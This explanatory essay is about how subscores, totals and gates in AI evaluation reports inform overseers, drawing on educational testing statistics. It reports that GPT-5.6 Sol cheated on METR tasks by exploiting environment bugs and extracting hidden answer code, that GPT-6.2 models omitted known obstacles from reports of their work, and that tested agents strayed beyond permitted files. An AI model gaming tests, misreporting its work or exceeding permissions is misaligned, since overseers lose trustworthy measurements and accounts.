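# How the number and grouping of subscores in AI evaluations affect what overseers learn

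## Scores, subscores and the people who read them

In an AI evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of questions or tasks, grade its performance and report the results, either as one number (98% of responses safe, say) or as separate figures for each danger, skill or language. Regulators, company boards, safety staff and customers use these figures to decide what to do with the system, but they rarely have time to read them all. Report writers therefore have to choose how many figures to print and how to group them, and the choice affects what readers learn. Few experiments have measured what readers learn from reports on AI systems, so much of the evidence comes from older fields with a similar problem, including educational testing and public report cards on health care.

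### From items to a total

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the item, which is one prompt, question or task with its result. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine used in most areas of AI. Testers run the system on each item and mark the result, for example 1 if an image is classified correctly and 0 if not, though some tests mark speed or output quality instead. They then summarize the marks in a few figures, such as percentage accuracy.

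An item can be larger than a single question. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics to test whether its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 treats political views fairly. Both requests in a pair ask for the same thing, but from opposite political sides. The pair is the item, because unfairness shows only when someone compares the two answers.

Safety tests follow the same routine, but the grading is harder. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) from the nonprofit MLCommons. The testers send a chatbot prompts that try to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories of hazard, from violent crimes to specialized advice on health or money. A group of language models trained for the job judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's standard, and people rate a small percentage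 of the answers to check those judgements. MLCommons then converts the judgements into an overall grade and one for each hazard, on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

Those hazard grades are subscores, which are scores computed from part of an evaluation, such as one hazard, skill or language. The total is the single score that combines all the items or all the subscores. A breakdown divides the items into groups and gives each group a subscore, and the same items can usually be broken down in several ways. For example, the 12 AILuminate hazards fall into three broader classes (physical, nonphysical and contextual), so the same answers could be reported as three subscores. The first version covers only US English, but Ghosh and colleagues planned French, Chinese and Hindi versions, which would allow a breakdown by language too.

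There are two common ways to get from subscores to a total, and they can disagree. Suppose group *g* has *n<sub>g</sub>* items, the system passes a share *s<sub>g</sub>* of them, and the test has *n* items in *k* groups. Counting every item equally gives

total = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *n<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>*) / *n*,

while counting every group equally gives

total = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + … + *s<sub>k</sub>*) / *k*.

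If a system passes 99% of 900 English prompts and 60% of 100 prompts in another language, pooling all the prompts gives a total of 95.1%, while averaging the two subscores gives 79.5%. The two methods agree whenever the groups are the same size. With either method, a reader can calculate the total from the subscores and group sizes but cannot work out the subscores from the total. A serious failure in one group may therefore leave the total almost unchanged, a problem called masking.

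### How common subscores are

Subscores are already the norm in published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Twenty-nine experts coded the articles with a fixed list of questions, including whether an article gave scores for any specific subset of the task, for instance by difficulty. They answered yes to that question 363 times (80%) and no 91 times.

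The answers in that count add up to 454, nine more than the number of articles, and Bean and colleagues do not explain the surplus. Taking nine answers away from either side leaves the share between 79.6% and 81.6%, so the surplus hardly affects the result. The coders' level of agreement is a bigger worry. On a random sample of articles that two people coded independently, the pairs agreed on this question 70.7% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random to 80% of the articles would agree 68% of the time, so the label on any single article is unreliable, even if the overall share is about right. It is therefore safer to describe the share as "a large majority" than as "four in five".

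The question was also loose. An article with one extra row for hard items counts the same as an article with separate scores for forty languages, and a yes does not mean that anybody found the subscores useful. Another question in the same review comes closer to the purpose of a subscore. When a benchmark's creators described what they were measuring as having several parts, the coders recorded whether they had measured those parts separately. They had in 261 cases and had not in 46. Yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so few show how much chance alone could have changed their subscores.

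Two years before that review, Burnell and colleagues wrote that detailed breakdowns were "not yet widely employed". The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because Burnell and colleagues wanted breakdowns by features that plausibly affect performance, which is a stricter standard than a breakdown by any subset at all. They were also writing about AI research in general, where most papers present a new method and use test results as supporting material. People who write a paper about a test have more reason to break down its results.

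The review concentrated on conference papers, so it may miss tests that companies release without peer review. Developers' own reports follow the same pattern, though. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives separate results for harmful requests, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), longer conversations and election integrity. The report also compares how the model handles harmful requests in Anthropic's own app, where standing safety instructions apply, and when programmers access it directly without such instructions. This comparison divides the results by setting as well as by topic.

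### Readers and their decisions

Ghosh and colleagues list three groups of readers for AILuminate: companies that develop models, companies that build them into products, and standards bodies and policymakers. The third group is growing in importance, because policy and regulatory frameworks increasingly refer to benchmarks, as Bean and colleagues observe on a page presenting their review. Here, an overseer is a person who reads evaluation results to decide whether a system may be trained, released or kept in use. This includes regulators, a developer's safety staff, and the manager at a customer firm who can switch the product off.

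The information an overseer needs depends on the decision she is making. To release a model, she needs to know whether any result is bad enough to stop the release. To restrict a model's uses or languages, she needs to know where the bad results are. To decide whether to investigate further, she needs the same kind of information, but the evidence can be weaker, because testers can follow up a suspicious figure that would never justify a ban. A total score is most useful for comparing two models. Burnell and colleagues, who want more breakdowns, acknowledge that summary figures are quick to read and make comparison simple.

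Whether a new model counts as an improvement can depend on how a reader weighs its subscores. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, on cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also had a higher rate of over-refusal. A regulator worried about attackers would probably count that as an improvement, but a company whose security staff work with the tool all day might not. Any total that covers both results has to weight one against the other, and the two readers would want different weights.

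The AILuminate design serves different readers with two tiers of results. The overall grade is for non-experts, and the hazard results are for experts, on the grounds that different deployments have different hazard profiles. This is a sensible default, but it works only if the people who need the detail are experts, and they aren't always. A board member with no technical background may have to decide whether a product for teenagers can launch, and the grade for suicide and self-harm could matter more to her than the overall one.

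### Why more detail should help, and when it might not

A general argument for printing the subscores comes from statistics. The mathematician David Blackwell used "experiment" to mean any source of data whose outcome depends on both chance and an unknown state of the world. A test report is an experiment in this sense, because the unknown state is how the system really behaves and the outcome is the set of figures on the page. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) took over a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment is more informative than another if, for every possible decision and set of losses, a person who sees the first can attain any expected loss that she could have attained with the second. He proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment from the first by a calculation, with or without a random draw, and without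 knowing the true state.

An overseer who sees the subscores can decide at least as well as one who sees only the total, because she can compute the total from them. For example, if her rule is to approve any system with a total of at least 97%, she can still apply it, and she gains if some pattern in the subscores ought to change her mind. In symbols, if *s* stands for the subscores, *t* = *f*(*s*) for the total and *a*(*t*) for her rule, then *a*(*f*(*s*)) is a rule that uses *s* and leads to the same action in every case. The best rule that uses *s* therefore cannot have a higher expected loss than the best rule that uses *t*.

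Blackwell's principle is that, on average, finer information cannot hurt a reader who can process it without effort. A subscore may still mislead her by chance in a particular case, but an ideal reader knows how noisy each figure is and discounts it accordingly.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this principle to explanations of an AI system's predictions. A perfectly rational reader who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. By the same reasoning, a total adds nothing for a perfectly rational reader who already has all the subscores and the group sizes. Real readers do find totals useful, which hints that they are not perfectly rational.

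Taken to its conclusion, the principle also implies that evaluators should publish the result of every item, since every subscore and total is calculated from those results. Burnell and colleagues also ask for this, so that outsiders can build their own breakdowns. They cite an analysis which found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully report their results. The case for giving researchers item-level results is strong, but publishing them would not inform a minister, who will not read a thousand rows.

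Reading takes time and effort, so people read some of a report and skip the rest. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) gives an everyday example in which a drug company decides how much of its research to publish, and a doctor decides how much of that to read. The guarantee assumes that reading takes no effort, so it doesn't apply to the choice of what to put in a report. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows that even a writer who wants only good decisions from the reader may do better to hold some information back.

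### Three models with the same total

For example, a hypothetical safety test has 1,000 prompts, 10 for each combination of 10 hazards and 10 languages. Each hazard therefore has 100 prompts, as does each language. Three models each fail 20 prompts.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures by hazard | 2 in each | 20 in one, none elsewhere | 2 in each |
| Failures by language | 2 in each | 2 in each | 20 in one, none elsewhere |
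| Total | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Hazard subscores | 98% in all ten | 80% in one, 100% in nine | 98% in all ten |
| Language subscores | 98% in all ten | 98% in all ten | 80% in one, 100% in nine |

Blackwell's principle ranks either set of subscores above the total, but it does not rank the two sets against each other. Models A and B have identical language subscores and different hazard subscores, while the reverse is true of A and C, so neither set can be calculated from the other. Which breakdown is more useful therefore depends on the decision. A grid with a score for each of the 100 combinations of hazard and language would rank above both, with each score based on ten prompts.

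## Deciding which results must not be averaged together

The best breakdown depends on the overseer's decisions, so a report's designer should start by listing the actions the overseer could take, such as blocking a release, restricting a use or ordering more tests. Next to each action, the designer writes down the failures that would prompt it. Each of these failures needs its own result, because an average could hide it. The designer can average the other results together, since none of them alone would change what the overseer does.

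Which errors must not be averaged together with others can depend on how the system is used. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, sorts the errors of systems that read invoices and bank statements into five classes, from cosmetic slips to errors with safety or legal consequences. A wrong date falls in the middle class if a company uses the date only to search its files, but in the most serious class if the date sets a filing deadline. Lonkar also wants evaluators to fix the classes and limits before they look at the results. Otherwise, a developer who sees a bad result could reclassify a critical error as a less serious one.

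OpenAI already keeps some results separate, with different danger thresholds for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's safety report on the two models. Both reach the same levels in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reaches the "High" level for self-improvement. An average of the three levels would obscure that difference. According to the report, both models also did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An overseer who relies on a model's own accounts of its work would want that result reported separately, however good the other alignment results are.

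### Why no weighted average is safe

Suppose a test has *k* parts. Part *i* has a score *q<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and a positive weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the weights add up to 1. The total is

*S* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>*.

Lonkar proves that, whatever the weights, a system A can have a higher total than a system B but a lower score on a critical part *j*. If A gets full marks on every other part and zero on *j*, its total is 1 − *w<sub>j</sub>*. If B scores *b* on every part, its total is *b*. A then has the higher total whenever *b* is between 0 and 1 − *w<sub>j</sub>*, even though B does better on *j*. With five equally weighted parts, for example, A would get 80% and B could get 75%.

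An average can hide a critical weakness even when the scores aren't extreme. Suppose a safety test covers ten equally weighted hazards, and the critical one is help with building weapons. System A passes 99% of the prompts on each of the other nine hazards and 80% on weapons, for an average of 97.1%. System B passes 97% on all ten. A scores higher overall, although it fails 20% of the weapons prompts and B fails only 3%.

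An average gain of *wd*/(1 − *w*) points on the other parts cancels out a fall of *d* points on a part with weight *w*. System A is 17 points worse than B on weapons, so an average gain of about 1.9 points on the other hazards offsets this. If weapons had half the total weight, A would need an average gain of 17 points. A larger weight therefore makes masking harder, but only a weight of 1 rules it out, and then the total is just the weapons score.

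Lonkar's conclusion is compatible with using a total to rank systems that have already met every critical limit, but a total cannot show that they have met them. The proof also doesn't establish how often masking happens in practice, only that such pairs of systems can exist.

### An ordering system with one part broken at a time

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, measured masking in a real product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. They divided the software around its language model into layers, each with its own job, and wrote a group of test cases for each layer. The suite had 238 cases in 19 groups, and the agent passed all of them. The layer tests did not call a language model, so repeating a test always gave the same result.

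Zhang and colleagues then replaced one layer at a time with a broken version and reran the suite. For example, they swapped the scan that blocks hostile input for one that lets everything through.

| Fault | Fall in the total (points) | Fall in the matching subscore (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalates a request | 4.6 | 50.0 |
| Ignores signals of what the customer intends | 4.2 | 25.0 |
| Lets all hostile input through | 5.0 | 63.2 |
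| Never rejects an out-of-scope request | 1.7 | 36.4 |
| Stops rewording requests | 5.9 | 80.0 |
| Stops splitting a request into smaller goals | 5.9 | 90.9 |
| Cannot match words to catalogue entries | 26.5 | 95.2 |

Six of the seven faults each lowered the total by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the corresponding subscore by 25 to 91. The seventh, in matching words to the catalogue, lowered the total far more because many other layers depend on that step.

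Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result holds by construction. They wrote each group of cases to check one layer, so breaking that layer was almost bound to make its cases fail. They count as real findings that the total barely moved and that most of the other subscores stayed still.

Arithmetic also largely explains the small fall in the total. The group for out-of-scope requests had 11 of the 238 cases, so the total would fall by only 4.6 points even if all 11 failed. The fault broke four of them, which is 36.4% of the group but 1.7% of the suite. When the team repeated the experiment for a second client, Starbucks in Singapore, they used just 16 cases, so each group was a much larger share of the test, and the total fell by 6 to 38 points. A designer can therefore work out in advance how much a failure in one group could move the total.

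Zhang and colleagues say that someone watching the total could mistake a fall of a few points for ordinary variation. That is plausible for tests with a live model, whose results vary from run to run. But every case in their own suite had passed before, so even one new failure would stand out. The subscores there were more useful for locating the fault than for detecting it. The subscore that matched the fault fell the most of all 19 in five of the seven trials, and was among the three that fell most in every trial.

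The evidence on naturally occurring faults is weaker. The team recreated two bugs from the product's history, and neither changed any subscore because none of the cases covered the behaviour in question. In another incident, a badly judged fix stopped the agent from placing orders that customers had explicitly confirmed. This happened in about half of the rounds in the affected period. The group of tests that should have caught the fault was empty, an automated judge's overall signal hardly moved, and people found the fault only through an exhaustive review.

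The suite labels an empty group "uncovered" instead of giving it 100%. AI safety reports should likewise show when nobody has tested for a failure on the overseer's list. The study provides less evidence about safety failures themselves, because the team chose not to break the agent's checks on prices and allergens.

### The 2023 case against totals

Burnell and colleagues criticized totals in *Science* in 2023, before these agents existed, when AI researchers were competing for the top places on leaderboards that ranked systems by a single number. Their main example was a system that labelled faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but mislabelled 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also criticized the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, for using a simple average, which gave a task about sports as much weight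 as one about cause and effect.

Most new benchmarks now come with some breakdown, so that part of the argument has largely succeeded. Another of their examples is harder to deal with. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had found, and the researchers couldn't easily explain why. A designer who listed the important patient groups beforehand would probably not have separated out those cases. A list of critical failures covers only what its author can foresee, so investigators also need the results for individual items.

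Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that breakdowns require someone to label every item with its features, and that comparing more groups makes researchers more likely to find a striking difference by chance. They therefore advised researchers to choose the important features in advance where possible. A list of decisions gives researchers a reason to choose some features over others.

They also warned that a total depends on the items in the test as well as on the system. If someone retested the face classifier using only light-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise sharply even though the system had not changed. This matters most when comparing systems that were given different tests.

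### When the better system gets the lower total

Suppose that testers give two systems, N and O, 1,000 items each, but with different mixtures of easy and hard ones.

| | System N | System O |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 810 of 900 correct (90%) | 470 of 500 correct (94%) |
| Hard items | 50 of 100 correct (50%) | 275 of 500 correct (55%) |
| Total | 860 of 1,000 (86%) | 745 of 1,000 (74.5%) |

O scores higher than N on both easy and hard items, but its total is 11.5 points lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because nine-tenths of N's items were easy, compared with half of O's.

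A reader can compare the systems fairly by applying the same mixture to both. If a share *e* of the items is easy, N's expected total is 50 + 40*e* percent and O's is 55 + 39*e* percent, so O leads by 5 − *e* points, which is between 4 and 5 for any mixture. The reader needs the subscores for this calculation, and she also has to know which mixture resembles the work the system will do.

Simpson's paradox can't occur when both systems take the same items with the same weights, because a system that is better in every group then also has the higher total. Masking can still occur, because the system only has to be worse in one group and better in others. A designer therefore needs to guard against masking in every test, but against Simpson's paradox only when the items or weights differ between systems.

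The mix of tasks behind an average can differ between models or years for several reasons. A company that sends its hardest customer requests to its strongest model may find that this model has the lowest success rate. Testers who attack a model by hand tend to try harder prompts once the easy ones stop working, so a well-defended model faces a tougher test. A benchmark's owners may replace old items from one year to the next. Testers may also leave out runs that crashed, timed out or broke the rules, and such runs are more likely on long, difficult tasks.

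### A total that depends on how testers count cheating

An evaluation from June 2026 shows how much such choices can matter. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated these runs.

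| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Leaving out the cheating also changed the mix of tasks, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a capable model. METR doesn't regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement.

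How METR counts the cheating can also reverse a ranking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol could rank either below or far above Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has an estimate of at least 16 hours. Even the lower ranking is doubtful, because the interval around Sol's lower estimate of 11.3 hours extends to 40 hours. METR has since published newer results, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

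The problem comes from the rule for marking each item, so breaking the tasks down by topic would not have revealed it. A clearer report would count three outcomes separately: solved within the rules, solved by cheating, and not solved. The cheating rate itself matters to a manager deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised. She should treat it as specific to the test, though, because METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

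METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this risk judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Four alternatives to a plain average

Several scoring rules limit how far good results can make up for bad ones. A gate is a minimum that a subscore must reach, whatever the others are. A designer can also report the lowest subscore, use a geometric mean (multiply the *k* subscores together and take the *k*th root), or multiply the average of the ordinary results by the score on the critical part. Here is how each rule treats the two systems with the weapons results.

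| Rule | System A (99% on nine hazards, 80% on weapons) | System B (97% on all ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| Gate of 95% on weapons | Fails | Passes |
| Lowest subscore | 80.0% | 97.0% |
| Geometric mean | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Weapons score × average of the other nine | 79.2% | 94.1% |

B has a slightly higher geometric mean. If A scored 99.5% on the other nine hazards, its geometric mean would rise to 97.4% and it would lead again. A score close to zero lowers a geometric mean sharply, but a score of 80% lowers it only a little, even though 80% may already be disastrous for a critical hazard. The geometric mean is also hard to interpret, because it isn't the share of any set of prompts that the system passed.

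Multiplying by the critical score has a stronger effect. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this method in HarnessAudit, a benchmark of 210 tasks for AI agents that work with tools and data under explicit permissions. Their overall score is

safety × (0.7 × task completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability),

where safety measures how well the agents keep to their permissions. With both models running in the same software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for task completion and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56. Their safety scores were 0.34 and 0.77, so Gemini finished well ahead overall, by 0.41 to 0.21. Without the safety factor, Claude would have led by about 0.63 to 0.54. (The text of the paper gives the best overall score as 0.32, but its table of results has 0.41, which agrees with the formula.)

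No safety score disqualifies a system under what Liu and colleagues call a safety gate, and good performance can still make up for poor safety. A system that scores 0.5 for safety and 1 for everything else would get 0.5, which beats a perfectly safe system that scores 0.45 for everything else. The safety factor is itself an average of three scores, and Claude's 0.34 masks a score of 0.17 for staying within the files and records it was allowed to use. A reader who sees only the product of safety and performance can't tell whether a low score means a system is unsafe or bad at the job.

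Using the lowest subscore avoids these trade-offs, since higher scores elsewhere can't compensate for it. But it leaves out every group except the worst, and a low score on a very hard set of prompts counts as worse than a slightly higher one on an easy set. Chance also biases it downward. If a system's true pass rate is 96% on each of ten hazards, and testers use 100 prompts for each, the lowest observed score will be about 93% on average. Adding more groups would lower it further, even if the system didn't change.

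Gates match the way an overseer uses a list of critical failures, because each gate corresponds to a result that would stop her. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies gates to advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. Its five gates check that the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model has understood the hazard, the action is within its authority and the plant's procedures, and the physical consequences are acceptable. Only a recommendation that passes all five gets a weighted score. The rest get no score and are left out of the ranking, whereas a zero would have put them on the same scale as acceptable advice.

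Leaving failures out of the average can hide them. If a model gave 60 unacceptable recommendations and 40 excellent ones, the average would still be excellent. Misra and colleagues therefore want reports to give the number of failures at each gate alongside the average. The gates depend on engineers having written the right rules for each plant. Misra and colleagues have not yet published evaluations of leading models, so *ADMITBench* is a worked-out design without evidence that it improves decisions.

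The main statistical drawback of a gate is its sensitivity to noise, since one extra failure can turn a pass into a fail. Suppose a system must pass at least 95 of 100 prompts, and results on different prompts are independent. A system with a true pass rate of 96% should pass the gate, but it will fail 21% of the time. A system with a true rate of 94% should fail, but it will pass 44% of the time. With ten such gates, one for each hazard, a system with a true rate of 96% on every hazard would pass them all only 9% of the time.

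Lonkar recommends applying the limit to an upper confidence bound on the failure rate instead of the observed rate, so that a bad system is less likely to pass by luck. The bound allows for the chance that the test made the system look better than it is. Even with no failures in 100 prompts, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/100</sup>, or about 3%. To show that its failure rate is no higher than 5%, a system could fail at most one of the 100 prompts. The system with a true pass rate of 94% would then pass only 1.5% of the time, but the one with 96% would pass only 9% of the time. Lonkar adds that separate 95% bounds on several gates don't give 95% confidence in all of them together, so a report with many gates needs stricter bounds.

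But a gate doesn't have to force a decision from weak evidence. With 100 prompts and a maximum failure rate of 5%, testers could pass a system that fails no more than one prompt, reject a system that fails ten or more, and run further tests on anything in between. Ten is the lowest number of failures that puts the 95% lower bound on the failure rate above 5%. The overseer should also see the number of failures beside the verdict. A system that failed two prompts and one that failed nine would both go back for more tests, but she might reasonably restrict the one that failed nine in the meantime.

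## Testing whether a subscore says more than the total

A designer can justify a separate score for each critical failure because an overseer would act on it. Most evaluations also produce subscores that don't correspond to any decision, such as one for each academic subject in a test of general knowledge. A report has room for only some of these, and the best ones to include give the reader information she could not have guessed from the total. Educational testers have studied this problem closely because students and teachers want a score for each part of an exam. They often find that a student's total predicts her ability on one part better than her score on that part does.

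### Two estimates of the same ability

Every exam score depends partly on luck. A student who answers 12 of 30 mathematics questions correctly might have answered 10 or 15 correctly in another set of equally hard questions. Her true subscore is the average she would get over all such sets. A subscore's reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of its variation across everyone who took the exam that comes from differences in true subscores rather than luck. Testers can estimate it by giving the same people two equivalent versions of the exam and correlating their subscores.

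Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary candidate, Mary D. Poppins, and data from a real exam for future primary school teachers. Mary gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but her total of 75 out of 120 is much closer to the average total of 78.6.

There are two ways to estimate her true mathematics subscore. The first uses her mathematics result. Its reliability is 0.85, so the best estimate keeps 85% of the gap between Mary and the average:

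19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1.

The second uses only her total. On this exam, each extra point in the total goes with an extra 0.31 points in the true mathematics subscore, which gives

19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3.

In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman showed how to find out which method is closer to the truth on average across everyone who takes the exam, though nobody can know which is closer for Mary. A subscore has added value if it predicts test takers' true level on its part of the exam better than the total does.

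### Haberman's test

Haberman measures the accuracy of an estimate by its proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE. The starting point is a crude method that gives every candidate the average subscore. Its mean squared error is the variance of the true subscores. If *e* is a better estimate of the true subscore *s*<sub>true</sub>, its PRMSE is the share of the crude method's error that it removes:

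PRMSE = 1 − (mean of (*e* − *s*<sub>true</sub>)²) / (variance of *s*<sub>true</sub>).

A PRMSE of 0 means the estimate is no better than using the average, and a PRMSE of 1 means it is always right. For the best straight-line estimate from any observed score, the PRMSE equals the squared correlation between that score and the true subscore.

An observed subscore is the true subscore plus random error, so its squared correlation with the true subscore is the variance of the true subscores divided by the variance of the observed ones. This ratio is the subscore's reliability, *r<sub>s</sub>*.

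The total is a less direct guide, for two reasons. It also measures the other parts of the exam, and it contains random error of its own. If ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and *r<sub>x</sub>* is the reliability of the total, then the PRMSE from the total is ρ² × *r<sub>x</sub>*. A subscore has added value if

*r<sub>s</sub>* > ρ² × *r<sub>x</sub>*.

Testers never observe true scores, but they can calculate ρ² from the reliabilities, standard deviations and correlations of the observed scores. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a school reading test with 55 questions on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The two subscores have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.59 and standard deviations of 6.65 and 2.05. The correlation between the subscores is 0.65, and the total has a reliability of 0.87. The calculation for comprehension follows.

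1. The variance of the total is 6.65² + 2.05² + 2 × 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05 = 66.15. Multiplying by the total's reliability gives the variance of the true total, 57.55.
2. The variance of the true comprehension subscore is 2.05² × 0.59 = 2.48.
3. The covariance of the two subscores is 0.65 × 6.65 × 2.05 = 8.86. The true subscores have the same covariance, on the assumption that luck on one part is unrelated to luck on the other.
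4. The covariance of the true comprehension subscore with the true total is 2.48 + 8.86 = 11.34.
5. ρ² is therefore 11.34² / (2.48 × 57.55) = 0.90.
6. The PRMSE from the total is 0.90 × 0.87 = 0.78, well above the subscore's own 0.59.

A teacher who wants to assess a pupil's reading comprehension should therefore look at the total score. The vocabulary subscore also fails the test, with 0.85 against 0.87 for the total, even though it is fairly reliable. Vocabulary makes up 55 of the 73 questions, so the subscore is almost the same as the total.

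*A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) reports results for a six-subscore exam that doctors take during their specialist training.

| Subscore | PRMSE from the subscore (its reliability) | PRMSE from the total | Added value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | No |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.89 | No |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.74 | No |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | No |
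| 6 | 0.87 | 0.66 | Yes |

On the second part, a doctor's subscore removes 59% of the crude method's error, while her total removes 68%. The subscore therefore has no added value, even though its questions cover the topic in question. The total does better because it draws on many more questions, and most of them measure nearly the same ability.

Sinharay and colleagues also show this without estimating true scores. They used the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' exam to build short versions with ten questions on each subject. Candidates' science scores on one version correlated at 0.42 with their science scores on another, but at 0.50 with their combined mathematics and science scores on that other version, so adding ten mathematics questions improved the prediction of science scores.

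### What a subscore needs to pass

Subscores rarely pass Haberman's test. In 2010, Sinharay applied it to 25 exams and found that 16 had no subscore with added value, although several of those exams reported subscores. In the other nine, only some of the subscores passed.

His simulations suggest that a subscore needs roughly 20 questions to add information beyond the total, and that its correlation with the other subscores must be below about 0.85 after correcting for chance errors. These errors make two scores look less alike than the underlying abilities are. To correct for them, testers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities.

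Meeting one condition is not enough. The second subscore on the doctors' exam has a corrected correlation of 0.82 with the rest of the exam, so it is distinct enough, but its reliability is only 0.59. Feinberg and Wainer offer an equation that combines the two conditions. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the subscore's reliability and *r*<sub>2</sub> its corrected correlation with the rest of the exam, the ratio of the two PRMSEs is roughly

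1.15 + 0.51*r*<sub>1</sub> − 0.67*r*<sub>2</sub>,

and the subscore is worth reporting if this is above 1. A subscore with a reliability of 0.9 would pass with a correlation of up to about 0.91, while one with a reliability of 0.6 would need a correlation below 0.68. The equation comes from simulations, so it is useful for planning an exam but doesn't replace the full calculation.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for either. A committee of experts identified seven areas of performance for a test of computer and information skills, but the candidates' answers showed only one underlying ability, and the testers now report a single score. Users' satisfaction is also poor evidence. Sinharay and colleagues point out that unreliable subscores will give some candidates accurate advice, and those candidates may praise the subscores even though many others get the wrong advice.

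These results show that a reader who takes a subscore at face value after it fails the test would usually have been better off with the total. The subscore can still help when combined with the total, since a weighted combination of the two often beats either one alone.

### Replacing students with models

In an AI evaluation, models take the place of students. The formulas stay the same, but reliability depends on which models the testers include.

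If a safety subscore is based on 100 prompts and the average pass rate is 90%, chance alone gives each model's result a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If the models range from old and weak to new and strong, their true pass rates might have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the subscore's reliability would be about 0.92. If they are all recent models from leading developers, their true pass rates might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the reliability would be 0.31 on the same prompts. An overseer choosing between recent models needs the second figure and should distrust a benchmark that reports only the first. The total's reliability also depends on the set of models, so testers have to recalculate the reliability of both the subscore and the total when the set changes.

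Correlations from only a few models are very uncertain. Thousands of people took the teachers' exam, but an AI developer may have comparable results for only a dozen models, several of them versions of one another. If a subscore passes the test by 0.80 to 0.78 with so few models, the designer has learned almost nothing about whether it has added value.

### How many signals the benchmarks contain

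Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure the overlap between AI benchmarks in another way. They use effective dimensionality, an estimate of how many independent signals a set of correlated scores contains. They start with a table that has a row for each task and a column for each model, and subtract each row's average so that easy and hard tasks count alike. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then splits the remaining variation into independent patterns. If σ<sub>*i*</sub>² is the amount of variation in pattern *i*, the effective dimensionality is

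ED = (σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² + …)² / (σ<sub>1</sub>⁴ + σ<sub>2</sub>⁴ + …).

ED is 1 if one pattern accounts for all the variation, and *K* if *K* patterns account for equal shares. For two benchmarks with equal variance and a correlation of *r*, ED is 2/(1 + *r*²). Two uncorrelated benchmarks therefore have an ED of 2, and two that correlate at 0.96 have an ED of 1.04.

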